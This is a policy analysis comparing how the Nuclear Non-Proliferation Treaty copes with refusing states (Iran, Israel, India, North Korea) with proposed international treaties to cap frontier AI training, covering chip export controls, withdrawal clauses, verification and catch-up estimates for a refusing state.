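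An association of pro-government academics has drafted a bill under which an attack on Iran's nuclear sites would trigger its withdrawal from the treaty without a vote. ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی* quotes the association's chairman, who argues that this would deter an attack and notes that parliament has trouble meeting after one. But the rule would also let Israel or the United States force Iran's exit by bombing its nuclear sites.

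Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, makes the fullest case for staying in the treaty. In an article summarised in Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, he accepts that the treaty's double standards are old and serious. But he argues that leaving to build a bomb would invite further attacks before Iran had a working deterrent, and that Iran would also lose legal and diplomatic protection. The risk of attack is real, because a government that had just bombed Iran over its uranium would be unlikely to wait out the three months' notice that withdrawal requires.

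Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the security committee, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. He says that Iran should leave once it has a nuclear weapon, and that announcing withdrawal earlier would only hurt Iran, according to Veto's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He also says that higher officials gave instructions to stay. If those officials shared his reasoning, Iran's continued membership would not be reassuring, but there is no public evidence that they do.

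Iran's need for foreign support gives it a reason to stay in the treaty. The Kremlin has said it does not want Iran to leave, and Araghchi has acknowledged that Russia and China oppose a change of doctrine, according to Sada El-Balad's *عراقجي*. Iran needs their vetoes in the UN Security Council. Leaving the treaty would also weaken Iran's claim to enrich uranium, which rests on Article IV.

If Iran left the treaty, its stated reasons would be far stronger than those North Korea gave in 2003, which were threats and a speech. Foreign aircraft have bombed Iran's declared nuclear plants twice. Other members would find it hard to deny that these attacks were "extraordinary events" under Article X, although the breach that the board found came before the bombing.

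For now Iran keeps the benefits of membership while inspectors see almost nothing of its nuclear material outside Bushehr. The rule has become nearly hollow without Iran giving notice of withdrawal. Grossi rejected Iran's complaint of double standards, pointing out that Israel is not a party to the treaty, so the agency has no power to inspect it in the same way. He is right about the law, but Iran's complaint is that the law works this way and that the country with fewer obligations was free to bomb the one with more.

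### What the Saudi–Pakistani pact says

Saudi Arabia is the country most likely to respond if Iran builds a bomb. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that it would do the same as soon as possible. On 17 September 2025 he signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, in Riyadh. The two governments have not published the text. Their joint statement says that an attack on either country counts as an attack on both and that they will strengthen joint deterrence, but it does not mention nuclear weapons.

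The only evidence that the pact extends to nuclear weapons therefore comes from officials' remarks, which conflict. Pakistan's defence minister first suggested that the country's nuclear capability was available to the Saudis, then played this down. Pakistan has always described its arsenal as a deterrent against India and has announced no change. The ambiguity may be deliberate, since it has no downside for Pakistan and might make Saudi Arabia's enemies hesitate.

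The pact came eight days after Israel bombed Qatar's capital, Doha, in an attempt to kill Hamas leaders. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region, so the attack raised doubts across the Gulf about American protection. But negotiations had begun before the attack, and Saudi Arabia has not become more secretive about its nuclear programme. At the end of 2024 it gave up an exemption that had spared it most routine inspections. A promise of Pakistani help could even weaken its desire for its own bomb, as American promises did in Japan.

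### Who did the damage

Responsibility since 2010 divides differently on each of the five tests:

| Test | Outsiders | Nuclear-weapon states | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons programmes | Israel's attacks strengthened the case for a bomb in Tehran | The United States joined the attacks; Russia broke its promise to Ukraine | None known to have started one |
| Supply | No known transfer under the Saudi pact | Russia and the United States gave no one a bomb | Saudi Arabia sought a holdout's protection |
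| Leaving or cheating | Israel's attacks gave Iran grounds to leave | The United States left the 2015 agreement, then attacked | Iran left uranium traces unexplained and shut inspectors out |
| Bending the rules | North Korea gained when the 2026 draft dropped its name | Russia apparently asked for the deletion | South Korea and Japan objected |
| Repair and enforcement | Israel's absence led to the failure of 2015 | Russia blocked 2022; all five weakened the 2026 draft | Iran refused the 2026 wording; 23 board members voted to report it |

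The strongest evidence that outsiders are weakening the treaty comes from Iran. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan sold Iran its centrifuge technology, and Israel, also outside the treaty, later began the air attacks that ended the inspections. Without Khan, Iran would probably have had much less enriched uranium when it was attacked. There might also have been no war in June 2025 without Israel, although the United States had often threatened one.

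Treaty members also damaged the regime. Iran hid its early nuclear work and failed to account for the uranium traces inspectors found. The United States abandoned the agreement that had capped Iran's enrichment, and attacking Iran's deepest enrichment plant, at Fordow, required American bombs. The 2022 review conference would have failed, and the 2026 disarmament text would have been weak, even if every outsider had joined the treaty and complied with it. On this record, Israel did more harm to the regime after 2010 than the other three outsiders, and nearly all of that harm depended on American help.

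The case that the treaty is mostly intact also rests on Iran. Its foreign minister still says that it will stay in the treaty, even though two nuclear-armed states have bombed it and killed its leader. No other member has announced that it is leaving either, and none is known to have begun a weapons programme in response to the war. But the evidence about weapons programmes depends on inspections, and inspectors can't check Iran, where a new programme is most likely.

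## 2023 to 2026: What AI treaty proposals do about states that refuse

No government has negotiated a treaty to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, but researchers have drafted or outlined several since 2023. These proposals borrow much from the NPT, especially its export rule and withdrawal clause. They also share its main problem, because a state that can build advanced AI may refuse to join, as India, Pakistan and Israel did with the NPT.

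*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a short draft that Miotti published while at the AI company Conjecture. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would sell the best AI chips only to states that regulate frontier AI. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It has 15 articles with a commentary, and aims to stop everyone from building superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to control it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes a limit of this kind as given and examines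 when members should be able to relax it or leave.

### Why the drafters look to the NPT

Companies train frontier models by running huge numbers of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, on specialised chips in large data centres. Belfield compares this with enriching uranium, because both depend on an input that is hard to make and on plants that are hard to hide. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2, and he thought training runs could grow by the same factor again by 2030. A run that size would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

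The chip industry is also more concentrated than the nuclear industry. By Belfield's count, between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, while one to three companies carry out each of many steps in making an advanced chip. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers learned to train models with far fewer chips or to spread training over many sites.

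The comparison with uranium fails in one respect, because a fixed cap on computation would allow more capable AI models every year. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, while a simple bomb needs about as much enriched uranium now as it did in 1970.

### What the proposals would limit

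Miotti's draft would ban systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and require states to regulate those above 10^21. Members could not possess or use a system above the cap, so they would have had to give up GPT-4, which was already on the market and about twenty times over the cap. They would meet at least once a year to review the cap and lower it as methods improved.

Scher and colleagues chose the same cap but would apply it only to new training. Members could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were above the cap in mid-2025. They would need approval for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would also have to declare the location of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and inspectors would check what those chips were doing. Sixteen H100s, the largest group a member could leave undeclared,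 would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The draft also bans research into more efficient or more powerful training methods, so that efficiency gains don't defeat the cap. But the ban would bind only members. If a refusing state kept improving its methods at the current rate for three years, it could do with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP what takes 10^24 today, and 16 H100s could perform that much computation in about four weeks. The Council that runs the agreement could lower the cap in response, but only for members, and the search for illegal chips would have to extend to ever smaller clusters. According to the commentary, finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

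Belfield's proposal would let members go on building more powerful systems without a cap, under national rules for the largest training runs. The agreement would only determine which other countries could buy the chips to do the same. Of the proposals, his is the easiest for a government that wants to stay ahead in AI to accept, and it would do the least to slow AI down.

### Who has to join before a treaty can start

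Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it. The NPT needed 43 ratifications, including those of its three sponsors. No refusing state could hold up Miotti's treaty, but it could also take effect without binding anyone able to build frontier AI.

In Belfield's proposal, the founders would be the United States and its chipmaking allies. He sees a case for including China in an international AI agency, since members would then worry less about rivals cutting corners. But he considers this unlikely because of the general rivalry between the two powers, Chinese objections to American export controls, and American fears of espionage. China, which has the strongest AI industry after the United States, would therefore start as an outsider. The two rival superpowers drafted and enforced the NPT together, and the proposal would lack that cooperation, which may have mattered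 a great deal to the treaty.

Scher and colleagues would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. The Council could add members but would not have to. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it. Any country that wanted to train a model above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

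The commentary defends this on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and keeps decisions quick. A country such as India might see it as a worse version of the NPT, which it rejected in 1968, since it would have to ask two foreign governments for permission to train a fairly small model. The draft does avoid the NPT's best-known inequality, because the training cap is the same for the United States and China as for everyone else. The proposal predicts that a coalition of the two "would likely be able to attract nearly all other states". Washington and Moscow had comparable influence in 1968, but three states that could build a bomb stayed out.

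Finke makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that NATO's members and China sign but that some states with much less, though not negligible, ability do not. Finke thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier AI development would sign, because the signatories would believe that AI put them all at risk and would press the others to join.

### Chips as the reward for joining

Belfield models the Secure Chips Agreement on the export rule in Article III of the NPT but makes it stricter. The NPT rule covers only the goods sold. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless an international agency had found that state's whole system of AI regulation up to standard. The nuclear suppliers adopted a similar condition only in 1992, more than twenty years after the NPT came into force.

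He would build the system in stages. Governments would first give each chip a unique number and record its owners in a register, then make each seller responsible for chips that go missing. Later chips could prove where they are by answering a coded signal, since a chip farther away than its owner claimed would take longer to reply. Manufacturers could also design chips that slow down or stop without regular authorisation. Members would wait until the last stage to use their control of supply and withhold chips from states that had not joined. The threat would be effective because chips become outdated within months or years, so a refusing state could not rely on a stockpile for long.

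Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips encourages smuggling and gives refusing states a reason to develop their own chips or find ways to use fewer. It would also divide the world into those who may have a dangerous technology and those who may not, a familiar complaint about the NPT, and he expects big buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it. China might see the agreement as another hostile act. He replies that American controls already cut China off, and that the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

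Scher and colleagues go further. Their draft has a presumption against selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the agreement. Members could sell other advanced chips to those states only with authorisation and tracking. Non-members could still rent computing power in members' data centres, which inspectors would monitor, although the commentary suggests that members could forbid that too. Even members would need the Council's consent to buy chip-making machines, in case a state joined, built up a chip industry and then left.

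Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and many governments do not recognise it as a state. Although its standing under the NPT is unclear, it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues, who count it as a non-party, propose a similar arrangement for chips.

Miotti's draft treaty has no export rule, and a state would gain no chips by ratifying it. Its provisions on dangerous AI development only call for members to report suspected cases to the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats.

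Any such reward lasts only as long as the suppliers refuse to make exceptions. A country with a large market for AI could ask for an exception like India's.

### What members could do to a project that went ahead

Scher and colleagues write in a footnote that the NPT is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, but that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. They consider such partial success unacceptable for superintelligence, and compare one such system built outside the agreement to a mass nuclear attack. Articles I and II of the NPT prohibit certain actions by members themselves. The corresponding article of the AI draft also requires members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop everyone else.

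Under Article XII of the draft, members should normally begin with trade restrictions or sanctions, then freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the Security Council. If these fail, or there is no time for them, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. It must publish its reasons, say what would make it stop, and keep harm to civilians as low as practical. It may not annex territory or use the action to overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

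One member with "credible evidence" can attack without approval from the Security Council or the agreement's own Executive Council, which reviews the action afterwards. Since the Executive Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Under rules like these, Israel's own judgement of Iran's programme would have been enough to permit its attack on Iran in June 2025.

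The draft also requires fairly little evidence. It presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is meant to produce superintelligence, so members could treat a refusing state as a danger to humanity for training a model with less compute than DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and whose weights anyone can download.

The legal basis for attacking a state that never joined the treaty is weak. A treaty cannot take away a non-member's rights under the UN Charter, which forbids attacks except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The draft argues that self-defence against superintelligence may have to come before any attack. The Security Council did not accept a similar argument from Israel after the Osirak raid.

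Scher and colleagues cite sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer attack on its centrifuges and the strikes of June 2025 as precedents. They say a precedent shows only that governments can take such measures, not that they will work. The 2025 strikes support that caution, since inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium. The draft does not distinguish between refusing states with nuclear weapons and those without, although attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a nuclear war.

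### Leaving, and the case for four months' notice

Scher and colleagues copy the NPT's "extraordinary events" withdrawal clause but add conditions. A state must give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, a requirement similar to France's 2004 proposal for nuclear goods, which never became binding. After the state leaves, members can still take Protective Actions against it. The commentary acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea and suggests stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres.

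Finke worries instead that members could fall behind a state that never joined. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was well behind but has now acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the limit by the time that data centre is ready. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. This is shorter than in most treaties but longer than the NPT's three months, which Finke's appendix wrongly gives as six.

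The argument depends on the assumption that members cannot reliably predict or prevent a build-up outside the agreement. It also requires a high limit, roughly what one large American data centre now contributes to a frontier training run. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a thousand H100s could finish a run at the limit in less than two weeks. A refusing state would hardly need to build anything, and four months would be too slow.

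The two notice periods protect against different dangers. A year gives the remaining members time to respond to a state's withdrawal, but it also keeps cautious members bound while a refusing state catches up. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Without such a clause, a member might still try to leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely change of this kind would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, which would be hard to argue about a state that had openly refused from the start.

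Finke would also give the agreement a fixed term, as the NPT had until 1995. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

| Proposal | What it takes from the NPT | What it drops or changes | What a refusing state would face |
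|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Withdrawal for "extraordinary events", review conferences, a promise to negotiate in good faith | No export rule; two ratifications are enough | Reports to the Security Council |
| Belfield, 2024 | Exports only to states that meet inspection standards | No ban on the technology itself; the rival power probably stays outside | Loss of access to the best chips |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Leadership by two rival powers, export controls, the withdrawal wording | No tolerance of armed outsiders; a leaver must give up its chips | Loss of chips, then sanctions, sabotage or attack |
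| Finke, 2026 | Withdrawal for "extraordinary events", a fixed first term | No permanent commitment | Pressure to sign; members can leave within four months |

### The politics in December 2026

No international limit on frontier AI training is in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and they described stages that might lead to it. The second stage includes secure communication between American and Chinese officials, the third includes negotiation of a training cap, and the agreement itself comes in the fourth.

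The two governments have since taken a step of the second kind. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November. The Shenzhen agreement that month concerned nuclear risks.

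At home, the American government has preferred promises from companies. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and no court can enforce it. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, just after the announcement with China, he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*.

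Some people outside government support a limit. Tens of thousands signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Polls in the United States and Britain suggest that the public there might accept limits, but there is little evidence from most other countries.

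Under its present policy, the United States would be one of the refusing states, and the most capable of them. Scher and colleagues need it to help lead the coalition, Belfield needs it to withhold chips, and Finke assumes that it signs. Miotti's treaty could take effect without the United States, but the members would have no way to pressure it.

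## Testing the nuclear record against an AI restriction that one or two states refuse

The NPT survived the refusals of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so a supporter of a limit on frontier AI could argue that it too can survive one or two refusals. That argument holds only if AI shares the conditions that made the nuclear outsiders tolerable.

### What the comparison can show

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four groups: the early control of new technologies, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. No group is devoted to treaty holdouts, although any institution these works propose would have to deal with them.

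The critics Hatz cites object that the two technologies differ too much. Klyman and Piliero, among others, stress that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Other critics point out that software is hard to detect, that private companies do most of the development, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close, because nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic problems, shows which approaches failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too.

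That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not cover every use of it. Someone who cites the NPT's survival as evidence that an AI treaty would survive a refusal is making a prediction, which does require the two cases to be alike in the ways that matter. The 43 works also do not show how many specialists accept the comparison, because Hatz chose works that use it and left out those that discuss it without examining a nuclear case in depth.

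Zaidi and Dafoe warn that nuclear weapons are a single case, and Ord warns that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. The NPT's four outsiders do not solve this lack of evidence, because they faced the same superpowers in the same decades and so are not independent trials.

### What made nuclear outsiders tolerable

No outsider's bomb has directly harmed the treaty's members. India's 1974 test killed nobody, and its rivals had years to respond. Whether this record suggests that an AI limit could survive a breach depends on which danger the limit's members fear. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence, so in their view the first breach could be fatal. They think humanity could probably survive the other dangers they list, such as economic disruption, large cyberattacks and new biological weapons. A limit aimed at those could lose one state and still do some good, as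 the NPT did after North Korea left.

If Scher and colleagues are right, a state that built superintelligence would endanger itself as well as others, whereas an Indian government could expect its bomb to protect India. A shared fear of AI ought therefore to make refusal rarer than it was in 1968, but governments would first have to believe in the danger. Several works in Hatz's review point out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which removed any doubt about what a nuclear weapon does.

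The nuclear outsiders also started far behind and stayed behind. They hold about 4 per cent of the world's warheads, and the five recognised powers kept their own arsenals. American protection, which rests on American weapons, did much to keep Japan and South Korea from following North Korea. A training cap that binds all members equally would leave no member with a more capable AI system to protect the others. Members would keep their armies and their hold on the chip supply, but their AI would stop advancing while a refusing state caught up and then passed them.

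Chips resemble fissile material closely enough for governments to try the same kind of control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties of computing power that would help: training needs large sites that draw a lot of electricity, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and inspectors can count operations. The strongest argument that an AI limit could be easier to enforce than the NPT is probably that few companies make advanced chips. But a stock of chips, unlike a stock of uranium, becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

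Inspectors also lack the tools they would need. Ansari assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. They include counters built into the chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. Ansari thinks it would be enough if tampering with the devices left evidence, even if they could be defeated, which is the standard the IAEA works to.

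A refusing state would not let inspectors in, so outsiders would have to observe its work from a distance. Chips are not radioactive and leave no residue for inspectors to sample. Large data centres use a great deal of power and give off heat that infrared sensors can detect. But observers cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation by power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Software that classifies computing work has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators cooperated.

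Nuclear programmes were also hard to see, and American scientists visited Dimona for years without getting a clear picture of it. But a nuclear test is unmistakable, and AI has no comparable event. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that nobody currently knows what abilities a system will have before its developers train it, so members might not learn that a refusing state had crossed the line until afterwards.

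The largest difference is that a finished AI model is much easier to copy than nuclear technology. Iran bought centrifuge designs from A. Q. Khan but still needed more than a decade to make the machines work. An AI model is a file, and Barnett puts the size of the leading freely available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If a refusing state published such a model, people inside the member states could run it, and members would have to monitor very small groups of chips as well as large ones. Deletion is also harder to verify. Inspectors confirmed that South Africa had destroyed six bombs, but Barnett calls the verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips.

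Most NPT members gave up a weapon they did not want, in return for reactors. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, concede that no historical case is a perfect match, partly because the banned technologies usually had modest short-term benefits. AI, however, is likely to be very useful to companies and armies well before the point at which Barnett and Scher think progress must stop. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would require giving up useful abilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Members could go on using existing models, which would reduce the sacrifice at first, but it would grow each year that a refusing state's models improved.

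### How long a refusing state would need

Simple arithmetic shows how much these features matter. Suppose a refusing state can train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and the capability that members fear needs 10^27 FLOP with today's algorithms. The gap is a factor of 100. Let *a* be the factor by which better algorithms cut the required computation each year, and *h* the factor by which the state's own computing power grows each year. The state closes the gap after *t* years, where

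*t* = ln 100 / (ln *a* + ln *h*).

If algorithms improve threefold a year and the state gets no more chips, *t* is ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If smuggled chips also double its computing power every year, *t* falls to 2.6 years. If being denied chips also slows the state's research, so that algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, *t* rises to 11.4 years.

Only the threefold rate comes from published measurements. The two FLOP figures are assumptions, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. The assumed doubling of hardware is cautious, since *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that leading developers gain a factor of 1.5 a year from better chips and 2.5 from higher spending, or nearly four combined. The 1.5-fold rate for a state without chips is a guess.

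A modest number of chips could put a state at the starting point, despite the hundredfold gap. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so about 1,300 of them running at full speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in three months. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost about $40 million. In the smuggling case, the state would need about 6,300 more over two and a half years. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so the state would need more than these figures, but still far fewer than a frontier developer owns.

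The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers measure badly. The threefold figure is rounded up from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. That is about 2.7-fold a year, which lengthens the 4.2 years to 4.7. The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (27 October 2026), combines four earlier ones into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year.

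Others think progress is much faster. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Scher and colleagues' draft, finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 and forecasts about 20-fold over the following year.

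| Estimate | Central rate per year | Years to close the gap | Range of rates | Years across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 4.7 | 1.8× to 6.3× | 7.9 to 2.5 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 5.0 | 1.5× to 7.5× | 11.0 to 2.3 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2.0 | 2× to 50× | 6.6 to 1.2 |
| MIRI | 20× | 1.5 | 2× to 200× | 6.6 to 0.9 |

The years in the table are calculated from each source's rates and assume no new chips. The fastest rates probably exaggerate what a refusing state could do, because MIRI measured how quickly developers match an ability that a leading model has already shown, and later developers can learn from that model. In an early example from Epoch AI, a smaller system kept 97 per cent of a larger one's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation. If members obeyed the limit, the feared model would not exist, so a refusing state could not imitate it.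 Imitation does not fully explain the fast rates, since some studies tried to exclude it and still found very fast progress. Developers may also tune their models to the tests that researchers use to measure ability, which would make progress look faster than it is.

A state that refused a limit on both training and research would probably also progress more slowly than the historical rates. Those rates describe the work of the whole field, in many countries, with much of it published. The state would be working largely alone, unless researchers from member states moved there, as Barnett fears.

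Many improvements may help only in very large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study that found a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. At the pace of that smaller gain, the gap would take half a century to close. But the study extrapolated from experiments far smaller than any frontier run, so it is weak evidence about a state that can already train at 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* discusses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as a test of whether AI can improve when computing power does not.

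The formula also assumes a constant rate, an assumption that would fail if AI systems began to do most AI research. Tadepalli models this feedback with a fixed stock of chips and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations, but warns that this share is not a probability. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and a refusing state would be short of these. Still, a state could move slowly for three years and then very quickly.

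The time a limit gains is the difference between these times and how long developers would take without one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of what the feared capability needs in the example. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together increase leading developers' effective computing power about tenfold a year, so without a limit they would reach the capability in about one year. A limit that one state refuses would therefore delay the capability by a little over three years in the first case, about a year and a half if chips leaked, and ten years if members denied the state chips and its research slowed.

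### A weak refusing state

North Korea started up its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and first tested a bomb twenty years later. It had its own uranium and a published reactor design to copy. A state in North Korea's position today could not make advanced AI chips and would have to smuggle them in. Barnett thinks members could manage a small number of such states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. The problem would become unmanageable if those states had enough untracked chips, even if the chips were a tiny share of the world's total.

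Weakness delays a state less in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. In the example, a state with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the computing power, would need 6.3 years instead of 4.2. Each further tenfold reduction adds only 2.1 years, as long as algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Members therefore cannot count on a lack of computing power to keep a state behind unless its research slows too.

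A weak state that refused the restriction would find it easier to steal a finished model than to train one. The NPT let five powers keep their bomb designs, and one of those designs reportedly went from China to Pakistan and then to Libya. A cap on training would work better than the NPT did against this kind of spread, because members would not have built the dangerous model. The main danger would then be that a weak state might improve an existing model or that a stronger state might share its own.

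Sanctions on North Korea weakened once Russia stopped observing them, which suggests that pressure on a state that refused an AI limit would work only while the great powers agreed on it. A protector could do more for a weak state in that position than for one that refused a nuclear limit, because it could let the state rent computing power in a foreign data centre and train models without importing chips.

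### A capable refusing state

India had its own scientists, a large market and friends among the exporters. A state like that fits the example best, because it could plausibly reach 10^25 FLOP with chips it already owned. Members might tolerate its refusal for some years, as they tolerated India's. But the nuclear regime had much more time to adjust. Exporters took eighteen years after India's test to require buyers to open all their plants to inspection, while in the example the refusing state would have the feared capability after about four years. The on-chip counters that Ansari describes would take at least five and a half years to develop and deploy, so members would have to rely on cruder methods such as counting chips and watching power use.

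India's 2008 exemption may be the most useful warning in the nuclear record. The suppliers gave way because the United States wanted India as a partner, and an AI coalition would face the same temptation with any large country that bought many chips or could help against a rival. Denying chips accounts for most of the difference between the 2.6 and 11.4 years in the example, so members could lose several years by granting one exemption.

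Members would also have to worry that other members would leave. In South Asia, the spread of nuclear weapons stopped with Pakistan, mainly because few other governments felt threatened by India. A capable state that refused the restriction and pulled ahead in AI would compete with every member's companies and armies. Finke's proposal for four months' notice of withdrawal reflects this, since it lets members leave as soon as such a state starts to build. That protects each member, but it could also turn one refusal into a general withdrawal.

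### A leading state that refuses

The NPT offers no real precedent for a refusal by the United States or China. France and China stayed out until 1992, but the treaty already recognised them as nuclear-weapon states, so they could join without giving up any warheads. Their absence weakened the regime's control of nuclear exports somewhat and left them free to help other states, as China helped Pakistan. The treaty did not require them or the superpowers to stop building the weapons in which they led, only to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race.

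Scher and colleagues would require the leaders to stop, so the agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the two governments accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those treaties limited arsenals that were already large enough to destroy either side. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from arming. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. They also cite the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

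A Chinese refusal and an American one would have different effects. If China refused, the United States and its allies could still withhold the best chips, though China would build more of its own. If the United States refused, the other members would be trying to restrain the country with the most advanced AI companies and great influence over the chip supply. The United States could also veto any Security Council sanctions, and the allies that make the chips depend on it for their defence. It is hard to see what pressure the other members could apply, and the arithmetic above would hardly matter, because the refusing state would already be ahead.

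Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt must extend to every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, it would probably take a couple of years for the next competitor to catch up. They base both estimates on a 2025 comparison of models by country. The example gives a similar figure for the joint pause, since a state starting at 10^25 FLOP would match a frontier of 10^26 in 2.1 years. Both estimates are for matching today's best models, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take.

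### Whether a partial limit is worth having

Six months or two years may still be worth having. Barnett and Scher describe a plan in which the United States stops first and uses its lead to negotiate a wider halt. Stopping would be a sacrifice, so it would show other governments that Washington took the danger seriously. They do not expect a purely American halt to last, because other countries would eventually advance. The plan is compatible with the demand for global coverage, since the partial halt would only be a step toward a complete one. Both the plan and the demand come from MIRI, so their agreement is not independent support.

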